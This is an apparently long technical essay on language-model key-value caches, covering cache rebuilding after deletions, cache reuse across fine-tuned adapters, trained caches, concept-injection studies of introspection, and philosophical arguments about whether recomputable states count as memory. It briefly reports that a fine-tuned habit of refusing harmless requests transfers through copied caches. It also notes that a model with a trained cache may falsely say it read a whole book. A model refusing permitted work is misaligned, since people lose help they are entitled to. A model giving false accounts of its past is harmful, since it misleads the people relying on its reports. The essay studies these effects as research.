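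To rebuild a cache after deletions, a program needs the deleted tokens and a record of when it deleted each entry. The timing matters because entries computed before a deletion depend directly on the deleted text, while later ones can depend on it only through surviving entries. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use such a record in training. They run the model over the whole sequence in one pass, with a mask that hides each deleted passage from all positions after its deletion.

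### What models recover from deleted text

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still read the block. Qwen3-8B solved 66.1% of the AIME 2024 problems this way. When the program instead recomputed the summaries' entries from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy fell to 50.8%.

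Recomputing the entries didn't change the words of the summary, so the drop must come from the change in the stored numbers. But lost information may not explain all of it. The model was trained only with summary entries computed while the block was in view, so the recomputed ones may have been unfamiliar. The lower figure is also based on only eight attempts per problem, compared with 64 for the higher one.

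In a second test, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a separate network to read it from the summary's keys and values. The network got 65% of the digits right for Qwen3-8B and 71% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% for guessing, although the summary was unrelated to the passcode. It still got 27% and 23% right from the next summary, which the model processed after the block was gone. However, a trained network may be able to read information that the model itself doesn't use.

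*AbridgeKV* (2026) replaces the written summary with learned pause tokens. Their cache entries summarize the reasoning, but their text contains no information about it, so the visible tokens are almost useless for rebuilding the cache without the original reasoning.

Penaloza and colleagues tested whether a model can report something that only the cache still contains. They assigned the model a fruit, had it write a sequence of numbers, deleted the assignment and asked which of five fruits it had been given. After reinforcement learning on this task, the model's recall was unreliable if it had written only 16 or 32 tokens before the deletion, but rose to 100% with longer sequences. In a harder version, the assigned object could be a television, but the question listed only fruits. The model still learned to answer "television" every time if the sequence was long enough, an answer the untrained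 model would almost never give.

The correct answer depends on earlier states and reaches the model through the cache, as self-access requires. But the answer is about a word the model had read, not how the model had processed it. The model also learned to do this through training, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary models do it.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) reports a related effect in models without such training. In one example, a prompt allowed the model to cancel an order only if its status was "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed only the cache entries for the status. The models still decided as if the order were pending, because the entries for later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks, already held the conclusion drawn from the old status. Recomputing everything after the status corrected the decision.

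These later entries could have held a copy of the status instead of a conclusion. To check, Li left the status alone and changed one token of the rule so that the opposite decision became correct. Copying the later entries from this version into the original reproduced almost all of the change in the decision. Li states that the status's own entries contribute less than 1%, but reports about 14% for one of the four model families. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it used the status again and decided correctly.

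If a model in this situation says that the order was pending when it read the prompt, the statement contradicts the visible text but correctly describes the text the model processed earlier. Someone who has only the edited text would think it was a mistake.

### Removing the trace of deleted text

A program can remove the trace exactly by rerunning everything after the deleted passage, which takes a lot of computation if the passage was short and came early. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested faster methods on texts that gave two different numbers for the same key. After deleting the earlier number, they asked the model for the remaining one. Removing the passage's entries and shifting the rest into place was unreliable, and so was telling the model to ignore the passage. Their own method trains a small add-on to the model that computes replacement entries to counteract the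 passage's influence. With it, the model almost always gave the correct number on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, recompute only the later passages that seem relevant to the next question. Recomputing 2% of the later tokens gave the right answer in 89.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Both methods aim to correct the answers without restoring the whole cache. After the 2% repair, the other later entries still come from the original text, so the answer to a different question might again draw on the deleted passage.

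Other programs start again from the shortened text. Kontonis and colleagues describe several earlier methods in which a model condenses its reasoning into a short text and continues from that alone. A chat service does much the same if it leaves a model's private reasoning out of later prompts and rebuilds the cache. Ordinary prefix caching can't preserve a trace of the reasoning in this case, because the answer's stored entries can be reused only with the prefix they were computed from, which includes the reasoning.

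When a service rebuilds the cache without the model's earlier reasoning, the visible text and the weights determine the cache again, and the reasoning affects it only through the words of the answer. If a user then asks the model how it reached the answer, the model has to infer this from the remaining text. To restore the earlier cache, the service would need a saved copy of the reasoning and its place in the conversation.

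Some systems keep both the cache and the text. *KV-LTM* (2026) describes a personal assistant that stores the caches of past sessions as long-term memory. If the operator changes the model or the prompt template, the system discards the affected caches and rebuilds them from the text. After a model change, the assistant's statements about an old session therefore depend on how the new model processes that session's text.

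### Separately encoded passages

Many requests contain the same documents in different combinations. To save work, a program can compute each document's cache once and join the stored pieces as needed. In the toy model, joining separately computed caches gives B a state of 8 instead of 7, because A's influence is missing even though A is in the text. If A is instead deleted from the text and B's old cache is kept, B's state still includes A's influence.

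Programs often repair this by recomputing some of the tokens. According to Li, CacheBlend recomputes about 15% of them, and EPIC recomputes only a few at the boundaries. Li also computed the cache for a set of instructions separately, adjusted its positions and inserted it into new prompts. In twelve models, the cosine similarity between the resulting logits and those of a full run ranged from 0.90 to 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. At 0.90, the model could still produce a different token, although Li calls the results indistinguishable.

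Rebuilding a joined cache requires knowing where the pieces begin and end, which text was processed together, and which tokens were recomputed afterwards. If no tokens were recomputed, a joined cache can't support some statements about the past. Suppose a model writes that it noticed a contradiction with the first document while reading the second. If the documents were encoded separately, no state from the second document can contain that observation, and the model could have made the comparison only at later tokens.

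### Caches from another version of the model

Companies often run several fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a small LoRA adapter. These versions can use one another's caches because their keys and values have the same dimensions. The cache for a prompt depends on both the prompt and the version that processed it, which may not be the version that answers.

Loos and Eberle (*KV-Cache Patching*, 2026) copied caches between fine-tuned models and their unmodified base models. They tested 12 trained behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had been fine-tuned to always answer in German, its cache for the prompt was usually enough to make the base model answer in German too. Habits such as refusing harmless requests also transferred, but skills such as extracting data in a fixed format mostly did not. Much of the effect came from a few positions,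 including the fixed tokens of the prompt template. These swaps carried over the effects of different weights, whereas Lorup's swaps were between caches of identical text that differed only in rounding.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested the opposite direction, in which a fine-tuned model continues from the base model's cache. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one adapter, but by 0.8 points with a second trained from a different random start. These modest losses fit Loos and Eberle's finding that skills depend mostly on the weights in use during generation. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the mismatch with adapters that leave the keys and values of the input text unchanged, so the base model and all such adapters can share those entries.

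Mix-ups can also happen by accident. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined stores that let several servers share caches. A server's own prefix cache may distinguish between adapters, as vLLM's does, but these shared stores left the adapter out of their labels, so two requests with the same text and different adapters could receive the same entries. In their tests, this reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64 without producing an error message.

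A shared cache therefore needs a record of what produced it. Besides the tokens, Song and colleagues list the adapter, the version and precision of the weights, and the number format of the stored entries. A program can recompute the cache from this record and the corresponding weights. Without the record, a base model might output a claim that it had been inclined to answer in German, and nobody could tell from the text that the inclination came from another model's weights.

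### Trained caches

A program can also produce keys and values without running the model over any corresponding text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a small cache to stand in for a large collection of documents. They adjust a fixed number of key-value pairs at every layer by gradient descent, while keeping the model's weights frozen.

The researchers first trained caches by having the model predict each next token of the documents. With these caches, the model could reproduce the text perfectly but was poor at answering other questions about it. The researchers therefore had the model generate conversations about parts of the documents, then trained the cache so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those it gives with the relevant text in its prompt. The resulting caches matched the quality of ordinary prompting on average and used 38.6 times less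 memory.

Cache entries trained by gradient descent need not correspond to any text, because the training doesn't require them to come from vocabulary tokens or to be computed from the layers below. One position in Gemma 3 4B has 2^18 possible tokens, but its cache entries have 2^1,114,112 possible settings, so almost none of these settings could come from a text of the same length.

Saving a trained cache is much simpler than rebuilding it, which would require the documents, the generated conversations, the starting values and the complete training procedure, including its random choices.

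A model with such a cache could easily give a false account of its past. One of these caches replaced a textbook of 484,000 tokens, more than the model's limit of about 128,000, so the model can't have read the whole book in one pass. But the cache's values were optimized to make the model answer as it would with the text in its prompt, so it may well say yes if a user asks whether it has read the book.

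### Feeding vectors back into the model

Kontonis and colleagues mention several methods that replace written reasoning with internal vectors. In a simple version, the model uses the vector from its top layer as the next input, instead of the vector of a sampled token. In the toy model, B's final state in "A B" is 12.5, and the next position would start from that number. No token has that value, so the visible text can't represent the step.

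This removes two of the limits described earlier. A vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960 bits of the top layer's output, compared with 18 bits for a sampled token. The vector also re-enters at the bottom layer, so a chain of dependent steps can continue without the model writing any text.

Rerunning only the visible text would leave out these extra positions and give different entries for everything after them. But if the procedure involves no randomness, the prompt, the weights and the number of vector steps still determine the whole cache, so a rebuild only has to repeat those steps. If the program adds random noise to the vectors, it also has to save the noise, because no sampled token records it. Rounding errors may also matter more, because a vector passes a small error on to the next step, whereas the error often disappears when the program picks the same token anyway.

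Such a model's reports about its hidden reasoning would depend on the cache entries from the vector steps. Someone with the weights could recompute those entries by repeating the procedure, but the transcript would contain no sign of them.

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network that rewrites all the keys and values in the cache after every 16 tokens during generation. A model with 4 million parameters in its main part solved 69.8% of multiplication problems with this network and 53.1% without it. To rebuild the cache, a program needs the weights of both networks and must repeat the rewrites at the same points in the text.

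The second network uses no causal mask, so it can change an early position's entries in response to much later tokens. If the model described the plan it had at the first line of a poem, it would be reading entries that the second network had since revised based on the rest of the poem.

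## What injected activations show about reading earlier states

In ordinary use, the text determines every cache entry, so a correct report about an earlier state could always come from the words alone. In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it processes some tokens, but leaves the tokens unchanged. If the model then identifies the injected concept more often than chance, that information can't have come from the text.

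### How an injected vector enters the cache

Researchers make a concept vector by comparing activations on prompts that differ in one concept. Lindsey took the activation for a word and subtracted the average over other words, as described earlier for "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared requests to talk about a concept with requests to talk about anything, followed each request with a range of answer openings, and took the direction along which the activations differed most. Adding the "cat" vector during generation made the model talk about cats, which is a rough check that the vector represents the concept.

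An injection after layer $\ell$ changes the residual stream at position $i$:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} \rightarrow x_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The keys and values up to layer $\ell$ stay the same, because the model computes them before the addition. From layer $\ell+1$ upwards, the model computes them from the altered stream. These altered entries stay in the cache after the researcher removes the vector, and they alter the states of any later token that attends to them.

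In the toy model, suppose a researcher adds 1 to A's state after layer one and stops before C arrives:

| | A after layer one | C after layer one | C after layer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| Injection at A | 5 | 10 | 17.33 |
| Cache rebuilt from "A B" before C | 4 | 10 | 17 |

The researcher does not intervene at C, but in layer two C reads a 5 where the text alone would give a 4. If the researcher picks one of nine concepts at random, the cache can hold up to $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of information about the choice, none of which is in the text.

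Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, confirmed that an injection changes later positions through attention. They injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences, then stopped later positions from attending to that sentence in the layers above the injection. The change at the later positions disappeared completely.

The trace doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. Rubin and colleagues also injected vectors into networks with random weights and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at a later token. With vectors eight times as long as a typical activation, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with 11% for guessing.

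Researchers can also write to the cache directly. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers two models by changing only the values in their caches, and nearly all of the effect comes from the middle third of the layers.

### Rebuilding the cache as a control

The proof suggests a control for these experiments. After the injection, the researcher discards the cache, runs the same tokens again without the vector and asks the same question. The trace of the injection should vanish, as in the last row of the table. If the model still reports the injection, the report must have a source other than the discarded cache.

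No study seems to have run this as a separate, named control, but some have done the equivalent. Thebes published the first version of the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, along with its code. The program builds two caches from the same tokens, one with the injected vector and one without. The cache without the vector is the one a rebuild would produce. When asked about an injected thought, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8% with that cache and 53% with the cache that contained the "cat" vector.

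*VERS* (2026) makes a similar comparison for ordinary text. It edits a reasoning model's activations at certain breaks in its answers, then runs each finished answer through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. Just after an edit, the probabilities of the tokens changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other 99% of tokens only through the cache, and the probabilities of those tokens hardly changed. An altered cache can therefore have little effect on the text, so its effect on self-reports needs a separate test.

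The rebuild has to come before the model begins its report, because once the model has written "bread", the word is part of the text and the rebuilt cache will contain it too.

### Injected concepts in Claude

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the publicly released models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

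A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Random vectors needed about four times the strength to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

These results are weak evidence about access to earlier states, because Lindsey kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so the model could have responded to its present activations. In a more relevant experiment, Lindsey added the vector only at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models tested did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most accurate. The injected word therefore reached the answer through the cache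 without overwriting the sentence. Lindsey regards this as proof that the ability exists, but not that it is general, since removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse at the task. The experiment with prefilled words, described earlier, also altered only earlier tokens.

### An injection limited to the first turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment around the cache. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. The conversation opened with a message about the experiment and a fixed reply containing only a pair of brackets. While the model computed the cache for these two messages, the researchers added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, appended a question about the injection and the words "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next token was "yes".

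The prompts varied in how they described the intervention and in which background document they included. The first version of the study combined four descriptions with four documents, according to the post about it by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues. The current version has six documents, for 24 prompts in all. One description is correct, one falsely says that the researcher has retrained the weights, one is vague and one is poetic. The documents include meaningless filler, a text about gardening, and a text arguing that models can introspect. The introspection text combines janus's argument about routes through the cache with the abstract of Lindsey's study.

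With the correct description and no document, an injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Adding the document on introspection raised that probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. These figures are probabilities, not the share of trials in which the model answered "yes". In Thebes's version, the "bread" vector raised the probability of "yes" to only 20%, so greedy decoding would still have produced "no".

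The vague prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The model's accuracy on it, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from 68% to 84% across documents and was highest with the meaningless filler. With the correct description, accuracy reached at most 70%. It was about the same with the false description, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention had taken place. The vague question is also easier, because a model can answer it if the concept is still active, without registering that it was injected.

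A vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 points. This control is weaker than it looks, because a probability near zero barely moves even when the underlying scores (logits) change a lot. In a rough conversion of Thebes's figures to logits, the "cat" vector raised "yes" relative to "no" by about 5 on the question about injection and by about 1.6 on the obvious questions. A general tendency to say "yes" therefore explains part of the effect, but not most of it. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors.

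Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. To see how the answer developed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. With the correct description and the document on introspection in the prompt, the answers at layer 62 contained 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept. With the best of the 24 prompts, they contained 1.66 bits. With the first prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" and "truth", but it also often chose them when other concepts had been injected. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

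Measured with the logit lens, the probability of "yes" begins to rise at about layer 48, approaches 100% between layers 58 and 62 after an injection, and falls sharply in the last two or three layers. It may fall because the model learned in training to deny such abilities, or because the model defaults to "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test these explanations. Only part of the peak reflects detection, since Thebes found a smaller rise in the same layers without any injection.

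Two larger models gave similar signals but responded differently to the prompts. With the correct description, the document on introspection brought Qwen2.5-72B to 88.6% accuracy. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection.

### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, show that yes-or-no questions can be misleading. They injected vectors into a sentence read by Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. After correcting for its usual preference for "no", they got an apparent accuracy of 97.3% at the lowest layer and the highest strength. But the same injection shifted the model towards "yes" by 3.19 logits on this question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts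 were nearly identical at every layer and strength, so the results gave no evidence that the model had detected the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, reports the same bias and notes that larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have it.

A general tendency to say "yes" can't help a model choose between sentences, so Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection in up to 83% of cases. They repeated each trial with the strengths swapped to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence.

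Both abilities depended on injecting in the lowest layers. Accuracy peaked at layers 2 and 3 and fell to chance by about layer 11. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the number of layers left after the injection. Attention heads can find an altered sentence soon after the injection, but the model needs another 10 to 15 layers to turn this into an answer, and the change fades over those layers. This fits the general limit on using stored results from high layers.

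The best layer for injection differs between experiments, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Rubin and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 without the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. It found the altered sentence among nine in 89.6% of cases when they injected at the bottom layer, but in only 37.7% when they injected at layer 6.

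Their work also suggests that finding the altered sentence is easier than it sounds. After a small fraction of OLMo's training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the model's activations in 98.3% of cases, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Later training taught the model to report something that was already easy to read from its activations. A model that can find the altered sentence can't necessarily describe the rest of its computation.

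### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, counting only coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. It never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 30 trials without one, but with so few trials, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

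"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average.

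One of their experiments separates the effect of the cache from that of the ongoing injection. They stopped adding the vector when the prompt ended, before Qwen answered. Detection hardly changed, so it mostly relied on what the model had already stored. Stopping the injection made Qwen mention the concept much less often when the vector had been added at layer 50 or above, but made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. For injections at these lower layers, the cache seems to preserve enough of the concept to influence the answer.

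Detection was also less specific than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer that gave good results, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials under a strong injection. It reported an injection in itself more often than that, so some detection remains after these comparisons.

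Lederman and Mahowald object that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show only that the concept persists in the cache, not that the model recognizes it as injected. A number from a shuffled list is better evidence than a mention of the concept, because a bias toward saying "bread" doesn't produce the right number. But a model could match a lingering concept to the list without registering where the concept came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The two studies are compatible if the cache holds information about the concept that the model uses when choosing from a list but mostly fails to use in a free answer.

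### The circuit behind the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two kinds of internal features. Gates make the model answer "no" by default. Evidence carriers, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a shared set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the gap between detection and naming in Qwen.

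Macar and colleagues also argue that detection is not simply the result of injected vectors pushing the model towards answering "yes". If a push along one direction in the activations were responsible, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They injected the difference between two concept vectors, as well as its opposite, and both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

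The circuit is absent in the base model, which reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The base OLMo model could still find altered sentences, but that task doesn't require it to determine whether an injection took place.

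Training also makes models reluctant to report what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This reluctance might explain the late fall in "yes" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw, although nobody has tested whether the same features cause it.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads that read the altered entries. They injected a vector at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models located 44% to 66% of injections, though only with concepts that had worked well in a preliminary test. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether a model reports a change,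 and one or two heads in a later layer select the position.

The heads that select the position attend mainly to the token just after the injected one. That token's cache entries already contain a trace of the change, because computing them involved attending to the injected token. Rebuilding only the injected token's entries would therefore leave part of the evidence in the cache, much as the conclusion about the pending order remained in Li's experiment.

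### From injected states to ordinary ones

vgel and colleagues write that if models can detect injected concepts, "it stands to reason" that they can access their naturally occurring activations as well. The experiments do show that later tokens can use cached content that is absent from the text, and that this content can change what a model says about itself. But the step to ordinary states needs a further argument, because the text determines those states.

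The difference shows up in the measure that makes injection so convincing. Let $r$ be the model's report, $v$ the injected concept and $s$ an ordinary earlier state. In exact arithmetic,

$$I(r; v \mid \text{text}, \text{weights}) > 0 \quad\text{is possible, but}\quad I(r; s \mid \text{text}, \text{weights}) = 0.$$

The second quantity is zero because $s$ can't vary once the text and the weights are fixed. It would be zero even if the model read $s$ from the cache every time it described itself. Rebuilding the cache has the same limitation. It erases an injected concept but restores an ordinary state, so a report on an ordinary state stays the same whether the model had read that state or worked it out again. vgel and colleagues say that providers can recompute the cache without any difference to the model, which is true of an ordinary cache but not of the caches in their experiment.

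The best reason to extend the result to ordinary activations is that an attention head compares queries with keys in the same way whether or not the keys were computed from injected activations. The planned rhymes in Gemma 2 also show that the model reads ordinary stored results at later tokens. Lindsey adds that models never encounter injections in training, so the mechanisms that detect them must have developed for some other purpose. That purpose presumably involves ordinary activations.

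Detecting an injection need not involve describing earlier states, however. An injected vector is often several times as long as a typical activation, and the cache it produces may be unlike any that a text could produce. A circuit that responds to unusual activations would detect the injection but would not respond to an ordinary state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models confuse injections with odd prompts, which also suggests a general response to anything unusual. A model's ability to say that something is wrong therefore supports few conclusions about its ordinary self-reports. Its ability to identify a stored concept is more relevant but less reliable.

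Swapping in cache entries from another ordinary prompt avoids the problem of unnatural vectors. When G. and Lindsey did this with the haggis question, the model's answer matched the swapped-in entries. Reports can therefore depend on ordinary stored states, at least when these conflict with the visible text.

To test whether a model reads earlier states that agree with the text, a researcher could ask it about an intermediate result that takes too much computation to redo at one position. The researcher would then blur the upper-layer entries where the model had stored the result and leave the lowest layers, which identify the words, intact. If the model could still repeat the passage but no longer report the result, its earlier reports had probably relied on the stored computation. The blurring could also disrupt the model in other ways, so the test would need comparison questions of similar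 difficulty whose answers don't depend on the blurred entries.

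## Whether a recomputable state counts as a memory

Suppose a model does read stored results when it describes what it did earlier. A sceptic can still deny that it remembers anything, because the program could have deleted those results and computed them again from the text. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The text and the weights determine every entry in the cache.
2. The model therefore retains nothing from its earlier processing beyond the text.
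3. A system that retains nothing beyond a text can only consult that text again.
4. So a model that describes its earlier states is rereading, not remembering.

The proof supports step 1, up to rounding, if "text" means the whole prefix. When Kontonis and colleagues rebuilt a cache from only the text that remained after a deletion, accuracy fell by 15 points. In step 2, "nothing beyond the text" can mean no further information, which follows from step 1 for anyone who has the weights, or that nothing else is stored, which doesn't follow. Someone who knows a poem by heart has no information about its wording that isn't also in a printed copy, but has still retained the poem.

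### A conversation as a textual record

In an online discussion of Comșa and Shanahan's elephant poem, a writer claimed that Gemini's account of composing the poem couldn't be introspective, because the state behind the poem was gone forever, leaving only the words as clues. The writer was thinking of an idealized transformer that recalculates every position at each step and keeps only the sampled token. After a reader objected, the writer retracted the claim, conceding that it is false for programs with a cache, especially while the conversation fits within the model's maximum length. In a longer conversation, the oldest tokens drop out, and states recalculated without them differ from the originals. The reader had also pointed out that people's internal states are just as fleeting and affect later reports only through the traces they leave.

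Pakniyat shows that the key-value cache is a state in exactly the sense used in control theory. It takes in the whole history of inputs and serves as the starting condition for the next step. *Position* (2025), a paper on language model agents, says instead that a running model has no state transitions in the classical sense. It also calls language models stateless because they keep no record from one interaction to the next, which is true of the weights.

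The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) applies the sceptical view to whole conversations. He calls a user's sense of talking to one lasting partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because each step is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Birch thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect these events.

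Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, uses Birch's view to argue that language models can't introspect, since introspection takes time and so needs a subject that lasts. Zakharova takes the standard for lasting from Derek Parfit, who held that a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires with the right kind of cause. In Zakharova's view, a chat history is an external store that the model reads at each step, and it can't provide such a chain. Zakharova accepts that models may have rich internal representations and some form of memory.

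This picture fits the messages that an app sends to a server better than it fits the computation. While a model writes a reply, each new token draws on the live cache. At the next turn, the app may send the whole transcript, but with prefix caching the server can use it only to find the stored entries. NVIDIA describes this pattern for software agents, where the server computes the growing conversation once and reads it from the cache on every later call. In a team of four agents, 97.2% of cache lookups succeeded. However, Beckmann and Butlin say that the cache is usually rebuilt when a conversation moves to another server.

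In mixture-of-experts models, the router chooses experts for each token in each layer, whereas Birch describes these models as sending each query to the most relevant sub-network. Beckmann and Butlin point out that all tokens still share the same attention layers, so expert routing doesn't interrupt the connection between earlier and later tokens.

### Public information and the subject of a report

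Zakharova's other main objection would apply even to a subject that existed for only one pass through the layers. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is somebody else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova adopts the view that this immunity comes from the source of the information. For example, the sense of how one's limbs are moving normally provides information only about one's own body.

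A model that estimates its sampling temperature from its own paragraph has no such source, only text that any reader could use in the same way. Zakharova compares it to a person who infers from a muddled paragraph that its writer was anxious, which works equally well whoever wrote it. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than they judge other models' output. The temperature tests described earlier found no such advantage.

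The objection doesn't cover every self-report. When G. and Lindsey replaced the stored question in the haggis experiment, the model's answer changed although the words of the conversation stayed the same, so the answer depended on something other than the public text. The cache also resembles bodily awareness in one way, since in ordinary use it contains only this model's own states. A self-report based on the cache therefore can't attribute another model's states to this one, but it can still be wrong about who chose the words, because a typed word produces the same entries as a sampled one.

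The experiments on injected concepts partly support Zakharova here, since Qwen3-235B often attributed an injection to a different model as readily as to itself. A model may not treat information from its own cache as information about itself.

### A cause that could have been rebuilt

A report can depend on a stored state even if the program could have rebuilt that state. Consider an adding machine that keeps a running total and prints every entry on a paper tape. After a user enters 7, 5 and 9, the total is 21, which anyone can work out from the tape. If the user then enters 4, the machine adds it to the stored 21 without reading the tape. To check this, someone could change the stored total to 30 before the user enters the 4. The machine would then give 34, although the entries on the tape add up to 25.

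The same distinction applies to a cache $c$ and a report $r$:

$$H(c \mid \text{text}, \text{weights}) = 0, \quad\text{but}\quad P(r \mid \text{text}, do(c = c_1)) \ne P(r \mid \text{text}, do(c = c_2)) \text{ is possible.}$$

The notation $do(c = c_1)$ means that an experimenter sets the cache to $c_1$. The entropy describes the cache in ordinary use, while the probabilities describe what would happen if someone changed it. In both concept injection and the haggis experiment, reports change under this kind of intervention.

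Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch along these lines. They call the connections through keys and values "attention streams" and count 64,000 of them leading to the 101st token in Llama 3 70B (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. This figure, like the count of routes between two states, would be the same for a model with random weights.

Beckmann and Butlin's argument from planned rhymes is better, because it concerns what the connections between earlier and later tokens carry. They say that Claude's "rabbit" feature performs essential functions of an intention, because it precedes the line and helps produce the ending it represents. They describe such connections as "quasi-psychological".

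Beckmann and Butlin also say that attention streams carry far richer connections than the transcript could preserve. In terms of Shannon information, this is wrong for anyone who has the weights, because the same model can recreate the states from the transcript, as they themselves explain. The claim is right about finished computation, since the live cache stores results that the model would have to recompute from the transcript.

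### The same argument applied to other systems

If a state didn't count as a memory whenever it could be recomputed, no deterministic system would have memories. Let $s_t$ be the state of a system and $u_t$ its input at time $t$. If each state depends only on the previous state and the new input, so that $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, u_t)$, then applying $f$ repeatedly gives

$$H(s_t \mid s_0, u_1, \dots, u_t) = 0.$$

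For a language model, $s_0$ is an empty cache, the inputs are tokens, and the weights determine $f$. If the human brain is deterministic, its state at birth and everything that has affected it since determine a person's memories in the same way. Random events in the brain would make little difference to this, since they could count as additional inputs.

A sceptic can answer that language models differ from brains in practice. Nobody has a copy of a person's brain at birth or a record of everything that has reached it, and nobody could rerun the brain. A language model starts every conversation with an empty cache, and the text is a complete record of the input, often only a few kilobytes long. Rebuilding the cache from that text takes little computation and is exact apart from rounding. The model can even read the text from the lowest layers of its cache.

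These differences greatly affect what deletion destroys. Someone who loses a childhood memory usually can't get it back, but a deleted cache can be recomputed in a few seconds if the text survives. The differences also affect whether an accurate report is evidence of memory. A person who correctly recalls details of an unrecorded breakfast is probably drawing on memory, but a model that correctly describes its earlier plan may have worked it out again from the text.

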